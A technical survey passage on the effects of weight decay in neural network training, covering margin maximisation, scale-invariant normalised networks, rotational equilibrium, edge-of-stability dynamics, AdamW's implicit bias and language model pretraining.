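A stationary point may be far from optimal. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) prove in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that gradient flow always finds the largest margin in fully connected linear networks. For two-layer ReLU networks, they construct a dataset on which, with positive probability over random initial weights, the limiting direction is not even a local optimum.

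Two training inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label 1, show how this can happen. Suppose that one of two hidden units starts out active on both inputs and the other on neither. The active unit's weight vector turns towards (0, 1), and this unit alone produces the network's output, giving a normalised margin of 0.125. Using one unit for each input would give 0.258. The inactive unit receives no gradient, so without decay its weights stay fixed while their share of the total norm tends to zero.

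Decay does not help here, because it shrinks the inactive unit to zero and leaves the active one pointing the same way. More generally, at an endpoint of the penalised flow,

λθ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ∇f(θ; xᵢ) / (1 + e^(marginᵢ))

The weights are a positive combination of the gradients of the margins. If the margins grow as λ falls, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the sum, which recovers the conditions in Lyu and Li's theorem. Wei and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion by assuming a global minimiser, which gradient flow with weight decay is not guaranteed to reach.

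Wei and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide two-layer network with a smooth activation, their algorithm comes within any chosen distance of the lowest penalised loss in polynomial time. The algorithm in effect re-initialises a tiny fraction of the units at every step. Chizat and Bach's theorem, which is also for infinite width, gives no rate of convergence.

### The path under small decay

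For linear classifiers, the penalised loss curves upwards at a rate of at least λ in every direction. It therefore has one finite minimiser, every path of the flow converges to it, and any two paths approach each other at least as fast as e^(−λt). Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025), in *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression*, construct a two-example dataset on which gradient descent needs about 1/λ steps, up to logarithmic factors, if the steps are small enough that the penalised loss never rises.

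The weights can take a less orderly path than their endpoint suggests. In *Ideal Paths for Approximating Logistic Gradient Descent Trajectories at Large Initialization*, Xiao and Jia (2026) study gradient descent without weight decay on a linear classifier whose initial weights have a large scale, R, as they might after training on an earlier task. As R grows, the path divided by R approaches a chain of straight segments. At first, only misclassified examples contribute noticeably to the gradient, each by a nearly constant amount, and the classifier corrects its errors in a time proportional to R. After that, the examples with the smallest margins determine the direction. In one case they study, the loss on a new input is close to zero at both ends of the path but peaks at about R/25 in between.

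Their theorem does not include weight decay, which would change the second stage most. Widening the smallest margin to a size comparable to R takes time exponential in R. For large R, decay of fixed strength would shrink the weights long before then.

Lyu and colleagues' theorem on networks with large initial weights also has a version for classifiers, in which training first reaches a kernel solution and later a stationary point of the margin problem. For ordinary initial weights, Boursier and colleagues leave open whether their slow-drift theorem extends to separable data. The difficulty is more than technical, because the curvature that holds the weights near the solutions in regression fades along with the loss on separable data.

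### Margins and test error

A larger margin tightens the standard bounds on test error. For a fixed depth and input size, Wei and colleagues derive a bound for the maximum-margin network that does not depend on the width and is proportional to 1/(γ√n), where γ is the margin and n is the number of training examples. They use it to compare this network with kernel methods on a task in which two of d input coordinates determine the label and the rest are random. The number of examples needed is proportional to d for a two-layer network at the global minimum of the weakly penalised loss, and to d² for a method based on the neural tangent kernel.

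They also compared training with and without decay, using 200 examples labelled by a network with ten hidden units. Both runs started from the same large random weights, reached zero training error within 50 steps and continued to 20,000. Averaged over 20 trials, the runs with decay ended with larger margins and better test accuracy. By the end, λt was 2, about the value at which networks with decay typically generalise on modular addition. Without decay, few hidden units switched on or off for any training example, so those networks stayed close to the kernel regime. This is good evidence that decay helps when the initial weights are large, though it does not show that the larger margins caused the better accuracy.

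Such guarantees require only a constant fraction of the maximum margin, as *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (2020) notes. The paper also bounds the margin from below along the gradient flow of a linear classifier. The logarithmically slow approach to the maximum-margin direction therefore weakens these bounds only slightly.

A larger margin does not always mean a lower test error. When the inputs have more dimensions than the training examples span, a classifier can separate the examples by using their noise. In the model of *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026), the maximum-margin solution aligns more with noise directions and less with the signal as the noise grows. Very weak decay leads to the same direction, so it would not help. Under strong decay (large λ), the penalised minimiser is instead close to the average of yᵢxᵢ divided by 2λ, so every example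 counts equally, not only those nearest the boundary. Rosset and colleagues had already doubted that maximum-margin classifiers predict best, citing experiments from the 1990s in which increasing the margin further did not help.

Test loss can also rise while test error falls. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on small photographs without weight decay. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent while the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. As the weights grow, the network assigns higher probability to its remaining wrong answers, and for a linear classifier the loss on them rises like ln t. Weight decay stops the weights from growing, which stops this rise in loss.

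### Classifiers trained with square loss

A classifier can also train on squared error, with the labels 1 and −1 as targets. Interpolating solutions then exist at finite weights, and Boursier and colleagues' two-phase theorem can apply if the network is smooth enough. At zero loss every training example has a margin of exactly 1, so the normalised margin of a homogeneous network of degree k is 1/‖θ‖^k. The slow drift reduces ‖θ‖ and therefore increases the normalised margin.

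Even the interpolating solution with the smallest norm may not have the largest margin, because squared error also penalises outputs above 1. Suppose a linear classifier is trained on the inputs (1, 0) and (3, 1), both with label 1. The maximum-margin weights are (1, 0), which give a normalised margin of 1 but an output of 3 for the second input. The only weights that fit both targets exactly are (1, −2), which give a normalised margin of 0.45.

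Poggio and Liao (2021), in *Explicit regularization and implicit bias in deep network classifiers*, argued that weight decay combined with normalised weights should lead the flow to the interpolating solution with the smallest norm. Without decay, they expected the result to depend strongly on the initial weights. They trained small networks to distinguish two classes of photographs, and the runs with both normalisation and decay depended least on the initial scale. The runs with normalisation but no decay also used a tenfold smaller step size, so decay may not account for the whole difference. The later two-phase theorem supports the drift towards smaller norms, but not the claim that the flow reaches the smallest one, because the drift can stop at another local minimum of the norm if the solution set is curved.

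## Normalisation layers and finite step sizes

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network to a standard size. Under gradient flow, weight decay on the weights that feed such a layer changes only the speed of training, not the solution. In real training, which takes finite steps, weight decay sets how far these weights rotate at each step and can change the solution they reach.

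### When the loss ignores length

Batch normalisation takes the input to a unit, subtracts its average over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling the unit's incoming weights w doubles both the input and the standard deviation, so the result stays the same. The loss is then scale-invariant, meaning that for every c > 0

L(cw) = L(w)

Differentiating L(cw) = L(w) with respect to c at c = 1 gives w·∇L(w) = 0, so the gradient is always perpendicular to the weights. Differentiating the same equation with respect to w gives ∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c, so halving the weights doubles the gradient.

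Now write w = ru, where r is the length of the weight vector and u its direction. The gradient cannot change the length and the decay cannot change the direction, so the flow splits into

dr/dt = −λr, du/dt = −∇L(u)/r²

The length shrinks as e^(−λt), whatever the data. To see what happens to the direction, measure time on a new clock s that runs at the rate 1/r². The second equation becomes du/ds = −∇L(u), which contains neither r nor λ. The direction therefore follows the same path with or without decay, and decay only makes the clock run faster:

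s = (e^(2λt) − 1)/(2λr(0)²)

With r(0) = 1 and λ = 0.01, the direction moves as far by t = 100 as it would by t ≈ 320 without weight decay.

Weights that feed a normalisation layer still drift slowly, but the drift doesn't change the function the network computes. Decay shrinks these weights towards zero, and multiplying them by any positive constant leaves the function the same, so weights that fit the data continue to fit it as they shrink. Weights that don't feed a normalisation layer, such as those of the output layer, can still drift as described for other networks.

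### How far the weights turn at each step

A finite step at a right angle to the weights always makes them longer. Let G be the size the gradient would have if the weights had length one. By Pythagoras, a step of gradient descent with decay changes the squared length to

(1 − ηλ)²r² + η²G²/r²

Per unit of flow time, the second term is proportional to η, so it vanishes in the limit of gradient flow. At any finite η it grows as the weights shrink, and eventually it stops the shrinkage. If G is roughly constant, the two effects balance at

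r = (ηG²/2λ)^(1/4)

At this length, the old and new weight vectors are equally long, and the component of the new one along the old one is (1 − ηλ)r. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore 1 − ηλ, so for small ηλ the angle is about √(2ηλ) radians, regardless of the gradient's size. The table gives some values for G = 1, and the number of steps the gap between r⁴ and its equilibrium value takes to shrink by a factor of e.

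| η | λ | Equilibrium length | Angle per step | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 3.16 | 0.57° | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.57° | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 2.24 | 1.15° | 1,250 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 1.78 | 0.18° | 50,000 |

If every gradient were ten times larger, the first length would be 10 instead of 3.16, but the angle would still be 0.57 degrees.

*Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (Li, Lyu and Arora, 2020) derives this equilibrium for gradients that consist partly of batch noise, and calls the product ηλ the intrinsic learning rate. Its equations explain a familiar pattern in training curves, where the error falls after practitioners cut the step size tenfold, then slowly rises again. The angle per step drops tenfold at once, but the weights then shrink until the angle is only √10 times smaller than before the cut, and the noise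 partly returns.

Li and colleagues also conjecture that the network's outputs reach their own equilibrium after a number of steps of order 1/(ηλ), and that their distribution then no longer depends on the initial weights or on η and λ separately. They trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits 500 times under each of three schedules, which had the same ηλ only from epoch 81 onwards. The average training and test errors of the three groups soon coincided. The weights themselves did not reach such an equilibrium in a larger network, where the distance between the weights at two epochs kept growing with the time between them. The conjecture is unproven, and it fails for some initial weights, such as those that leave every unit inactive.

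D'Angelo and colleagues found that only runs with large initial steps reached the best test error, in experiments that lowered the step size after 250 epochs. Li and colleagues reached the usual accuracy with a small step size from the start, but trained for 5,000 epochs. Large early steps may therefore mainly shorten training in normalised networks, although the two teams used different architectures.

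### Controlling the rotation directly

Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, extend the calculation to individual units and to other optimisers. Under AdamW, the length of an update hardly depends on the size of the gradient. For a unit with C incoming weights, one step adds about η²C to the squared length and decay removes a fraction 2ηλ, so the length settles at √(ηC/2λ). The angle per step is

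√(2ηλ(1 − β)/(1 + β))

where β is the momentum coefficient. For η = 0.0006, λ = 0.1, β = 0.9 and C = 768, the length is 1.5 and the angle 0.14 degrees. The derivation treats training as a random walk in which noise swamps the true gradient. That sounds drastic, but the measured angles in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and in a version of GPT-2 with normalised weights came very close to the predictions. Ordinary transformers are not exactly scale-invariant, yet they often rotated at nearly the predicted rate too.

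Kosson and colleagues also removed weight decay from AdamW. Their modified version keeps the length of each unit's weight vector fixed and turns the vector by the equilibrium angle on average. The table compares this version with ordinary AdamW under the same settings.

| Model and measure | AdamW | AdamW without decay | Fixed length, controlled angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | 92.2 | 91.1 | 92.4 |
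| Small vision transformer, ImageNet accuracy (%) | 72.1 | 69.3 | 71.3 |
| GPT-2, loss on web text | 3.18 | 3.21 | 3.18 |

With light tuning, the vision transformer reached 72.5 per cent. Weights of constant length cannot shrink, so the benefit of decay in these tasks did not require a smaller norm. This is much stronger evidence than the usual comparison of runs with and without decay, which changes both the norm and the rotation.

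The same analysis may explain why decoupled decay works better than coupled decay in Adam. Under coupled decay, the equilibrium angle depends on the size of the gradient, so different layers turn at different speeds. In a ResNet-18 trained this way, the speeds differed about thirtyfold, and accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than with AdamW. Forcing the layers to turn at equal speeds raised accuracy to about the AdamW level.

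Kosson and others, whose work Saether and colleagues summarise, later found that weight decay also helps a step size tuned on a narrow network carry over to a wider one. The standard rules for scaling the step size with width rely on assumptions that stop holding early in training, and weight decay then keeps the updates at a suitable size.

### What happens after the fit

The equilibrium needs gradients that do not vanish. Once a network fits its data exactly, the gradient vanishes and nothing opposes the shrinkage, at least for a while. Li and colleagues give a toy loss that shows what comes next:

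L(x, y) = x²/(x² + y²)

The loss is zero wherever x = 0, and it depends only on x/y. Under gradient flow, the size of this ratio always falls. In gradient descent, each step multiplies a small displacement along a direction of curvature h by about 1 − ηh, so the displacement grows if h exceeds 2/η. The curvature across the line x = 0 is 2/y², which rises without limit as decay shrinks y. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, weights that start near (0, 1) approach zero loss for about 22 steps. By then y has fallen to 0.32, and further steps move the weights away from zero loss. Li and colleagues simulated this loss from two nearly identical starts and got quite different paths.

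Real networks behave similarly. Li and colleagues trained a normalised residual network on 1,000 images without batch noise. It easily reached 100 per cent training accuracy but could not maintain it.

Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, prove that this instability can be useful. They define spherical sharpness, S, as the largest curvature of the loss after rescaling the weights to length one. At length r the actual sharpness is S/r², so it rises to 2/η as decay shrinks the weights. The weights then start to oscillate across the solution set along the sharpest direction. Larger oscillations produce larger gradients, which lengthen the weights and damp the oscillations until decay shortens the weights again.

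If the bounces have size h, they raise the average loss by about Sh²/2. Gradient descent can lower this by moving along the solution set to where S is smaller, and it does. For small ηλ, the direction of the weights follows a flow along the set,

du/dτ = −2g/(4 + ‖g‖²)

where g is the gradient of ln S along the set and τ is ηλ times the number of steps. The theorem assumes a smooth loss, a solution manifold with a single sharpest direction at each point, and a start near the manifold with a tiny random displacement. It needs no batch noise.

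In units of flow time this motion takes about 1/λ, just like the slow drift, but it goes downhill in sharpness instead of norm. It also happens for any positive η, however small, although the flow itself has no such motion. The two facts are compatible because smaller steps delay the onset. The weights first have to shrink to r² = ηS/2, which takes a time of

ln(2r(0)²/(ηS))/(2λ)

For r(0) = 1 and S = 2, gradient descent departs from the flow at time 1.15/λ when η = 0.1 and 6.9/λ when η = 10⁻⁶. At any fixed time, gradient descent still converges to the flow as η goes to zero, but the time of departure grows only logarithmically in 1/η.

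Lyu and colleagues study linear regression with batch normalisation on the output, which fixes the mean and spread of the model's predictions to those of the targets and makes the loss scale-invariant. Gradient flow, with or without weight decay, can then end at any interpolating solution, depending on where it starts. The sharpness-reducing flow ends at the minimum-norm solution from every start, because spherical sharpness at zero loss is proportional to the squared norm of the coefficients the model effectively applies to its inputs. In their simulation, the test loss fell from 0.26 to 0.16 after the model had fitted the training data.

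The same mechanism reduced the test loss from 1.12 to 0.013 in matrix completion with batch normalisation, where 32 per cent of the entries of a 50×50 matrix of rank 2 were revealed. There is still no explanation for why lower sharpness should mean lower rank in this setting.

Their largest experiment is harder to interpret. A normalised VGG-11 classifier fitted the CIFAR-10 photographs after about 680 steps of full-batch gradient descent, with a test accuracy of 69.1 per cent. Over roughly the next 47,000 steps, sharpness kept falling and test accuracy rose to 72.0 per cent. Training then became unstable, and accuracy jumped to 84.3 per cent. Without weight decay, the final accuracy was 66.4 per cent. The gradual phase fits the theory, but it accounts for only about three of the fifteen points gained after the fit. The instability brought the rest, and the theorem does not describe it.

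Batch noise may have a related effect on ordinary classifiers. Decay stops a classifier's weights from growing without bound, which keeps the loss above zero and the noise from vanishing. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that the average network then behaves as if the loss had an extra term ησ²‖J‖², where σ is the size of the noise and J holds the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights. In their runs on Tiny-ImageNet, ‖J‖ fell steadily as ηλ rose, but test error was lowest at an intermediate ηλ.

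### The edge of stability without normalisation

Networks without normalisation also reach the limit of 2/η. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness tends to rise during full-batch gradient descent until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers there while the loss fluctuates in the short run but falls in the long run. Most existing proofs do not cover this regime, called the edge of stability. For instance, Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent with weight decay enters a neighbourhood of the zero-loss solutions, but their proof requires steps small enough that each one lowers the penalised loss.

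Weight decay adds λ to the curvature of the penalised loss in every direction, so the sharpness of the unpenalised loss should stay near 2/η − λ. Saether and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error and full-batch gradient descent. They trained a small convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron (a network made only of fully connected layers), varying λ from 10⁻⁵ to 0.03.

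Weight decay slowed the rise of sharpness in both networks. In the convolutional network, the sharpness still reached about 2/η, but its oscillations were smaller and settled sooner. In the perceptron, the sharpness levelled off at a lower value once λ passed a critical value. With η = λ = 0.02, it settled near 80, whereas the simple theory predicts 99.98. The result held across six random seeds.

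To explain it, Saether and colleagues look at how decay itself changes the sharpness S (here the ordinary kind, without rescaling). By the chain rule, the flow gives

dS/dt = α − λ θ·∇S, with α = −∇L·∇S

The first term is the rate at which the loss drives sharpness up. The second, the alignment term, depends on whether shrinking the whole weight vector lowers the sharpness. At the edge, bounces of size x along the sharpest direction lower it at a further rate of ½‖∇S‖²x². In their model, the bounces adjust until the three effects balance, which happens at S = 2/η − λ. But if

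θ·∇S > α/λ + λ

decay alone more than cancels the rise, no bounces are needed, and the sharpness settles lower down.

Even the product of two parameters behaves this way. With λ = 0.01, its sharpness settles at about 2, no matter how much larger 2/η is.

Saether and colleagues measured both sides of the inequality during training. The perceptron crossed the threshold before its sharpness reached 2/η, and the convolutional network did not. This is a weaker test than it looks because, apart from the tiny extra λ, the inequality only requires α − λθ·∇S to be negative, meaning that sharpness would fall without any bouncing. They do not explain why this happens in one architecture and not the other. In a ReLU network with k layers of weights and no biases, sharpness at zero loss scales as the 2(k − 1) power of the weights, so θ·∇S = 2(k − 1)S. Both networks have three layers, which would make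 the alignment term about 4S in each. Both also have biases and a non-zero loss, but if the estimate is roughly right, the difference must lie mainly in α.

Two other details fit the model poorly. It predicts that the bounces die out below the edge, yet the perceptron's loss kept oscillating at a sharpness of 80. Saether and colleagues take this as a sign that training was still at the edge of stability in a broader sense, and warn against judging stability by sharpness alone. The warning is fair, but their equations don't produce these oscillations. The model also predicts that weight decay damps oscillations in sharpness as e^(−λt/2). With λ = 0.02 and η = 0.01, they would shrink by a factor of e every 10,000 steps, which seems slow given that the damping was clearly visible in runs of 4,000 to 25,000 steps.

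The answer to the paper's title question, whether weight decay enhances training stability, is a qualified yes for small networks. Decay lowered the curvature or reduced its fluctuations, but training stayed in the oscillating regime. It is unknown whether this also holds with batch noise, with Adam or for large models.

### AdamW and the largest weight

Language models usually train with AdamW, for which the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² is the wrong description. Besides rescaling each weight's gradient, Adam averages it over recent steps. If the gradients change slowly, each weight moves by about η against the sign of its gradient, and with decoupled decay the update is roughly

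θᵢ ← (1 − ηλ)θᵢ − η·sign(∂L/∂θᵢ)

A weight of size 1/λ loses exactly η to decay, which is the most that the gradient can add. Larger weights must shrink.

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove this for full-batch training. They assume that the step sizes never increase but have an infinite sum, and that the running average of the gradients decays at least as fast as the running average of their squares. If AdamW converges, each weight at the endpoint either has zero gradient or equals ±1/λ, where increasing its magnitude slightly would reduce the loss. These are the first-order conditions for minimising the unpenalised loss subject to every weight lying between −1/λ and 1/λ. If the loss is convex, the endpoint minimises it under this constraint.

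Every interpolating solution inside these limits meets the conditions, so the theorem does not determine which one AdamW reaches. In a linear model with two weights and one training example, with input (1, 3) and target 4, gradient descent with a tiny λ ends near the minimum-norm solution, (0.4, 1.2). The second weight's gradient is always three times the first's, but AdamW's normalisation removes this factor, so its gradient updates move both weights equally. Only decay then changes the difference between the weights, and with shrinking steps they end at (1, 1). In this example, decay still selects a small solution among those that fit the data, but with AdamW it minimises the largest weight instead of the Euclidean norm.

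Xie and Li checked the limit on a two-layer transformer trained on a small text collection in full batches, with λ = 1 and λ = 2. The largest weight stayed within about 1/λ when the two averages discounted old values at the same rate, or when ηλ was small enough compared with their two rates. It exceeded the limit with Adam's default settings.

At ordinary weight decay strengths, the limit hardly matters. For λ = 0.1 the limit is 10, while a typical weight in the noisy equilibrium that Kosson and colleagues describe has size √(η/2λ), or about 0.05 for η = 0.0006. Xie and Li themselves expect strong gradient noise to keep weights away from the limit, because noise increases the denominator of Adam's update much more than the averaged gradient in the numerator.

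### Language models that see their data once

D'Angelo and colleagues find that weight decay lowers the training loss of language models trained for about one pass over their text. Such models never fit the text exactly, so there are no interpolating solutions for decay to select among and little overfitting for it to prevent.

D'Angelo and colleagues attribute the benefit of decay to its effect on the effective step size, which is the size of an update relative to the weights. In the random-walk picture with η = 0.0006, the weight vector of a unit with 768 inputs reaches a length of about 5.3 after 100,000 steps without decay, against 1.5 with λ = 0.1. Without decay, each update therefore turns the weights only about a third as far. Larger relative steps move the model away from its initial weights faster but leave more noise in the result, and D'Angelo and colleagues argue that decay balances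 the two better. They cite a 2022 observation by Hoffmann and colleagues that the benefit appears only after about 80 per cent of training. This would make sense if the noise hides the progress until the step size comes down near the end.

Many models train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two to three significant digits. D'Angelo and colleagues report that decay also keeps training in this format numerically stable, and Kosson and colleagues saw GPT-2 runs without decay eventually diverge.

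The gain in loss is small and does not always appear. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares ordinary language models of a billion parameters with diffusion models, which generate text by gradually refining all of it instead of writing word by word. In a single pass over 96 billion tokens, neither kind benefited from decay, and both converged faster without it. The results may disagree because the runs differ in length, since decay has little effect in far fewer than 1/(ηλ) steps, but differences in the step-size schedule could matter as much.

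The result changed when data were scarce. In 96 passes over one billion tokens, removing decay severely worsened the ordinary models' validation loss and benchmark scores. Single-pass results alone therefore don't support D'Angelo and colleagues' claim that decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser, because single-pass training leaves little to regularise. The repeated-data runs don't refute the claim either, because removing decay also changes the relative size of every update. A run without decay but with the same relative updates, like the controlled-angle runs of Kosson and colleagues, would separate the effect of regularisation from that of update size.
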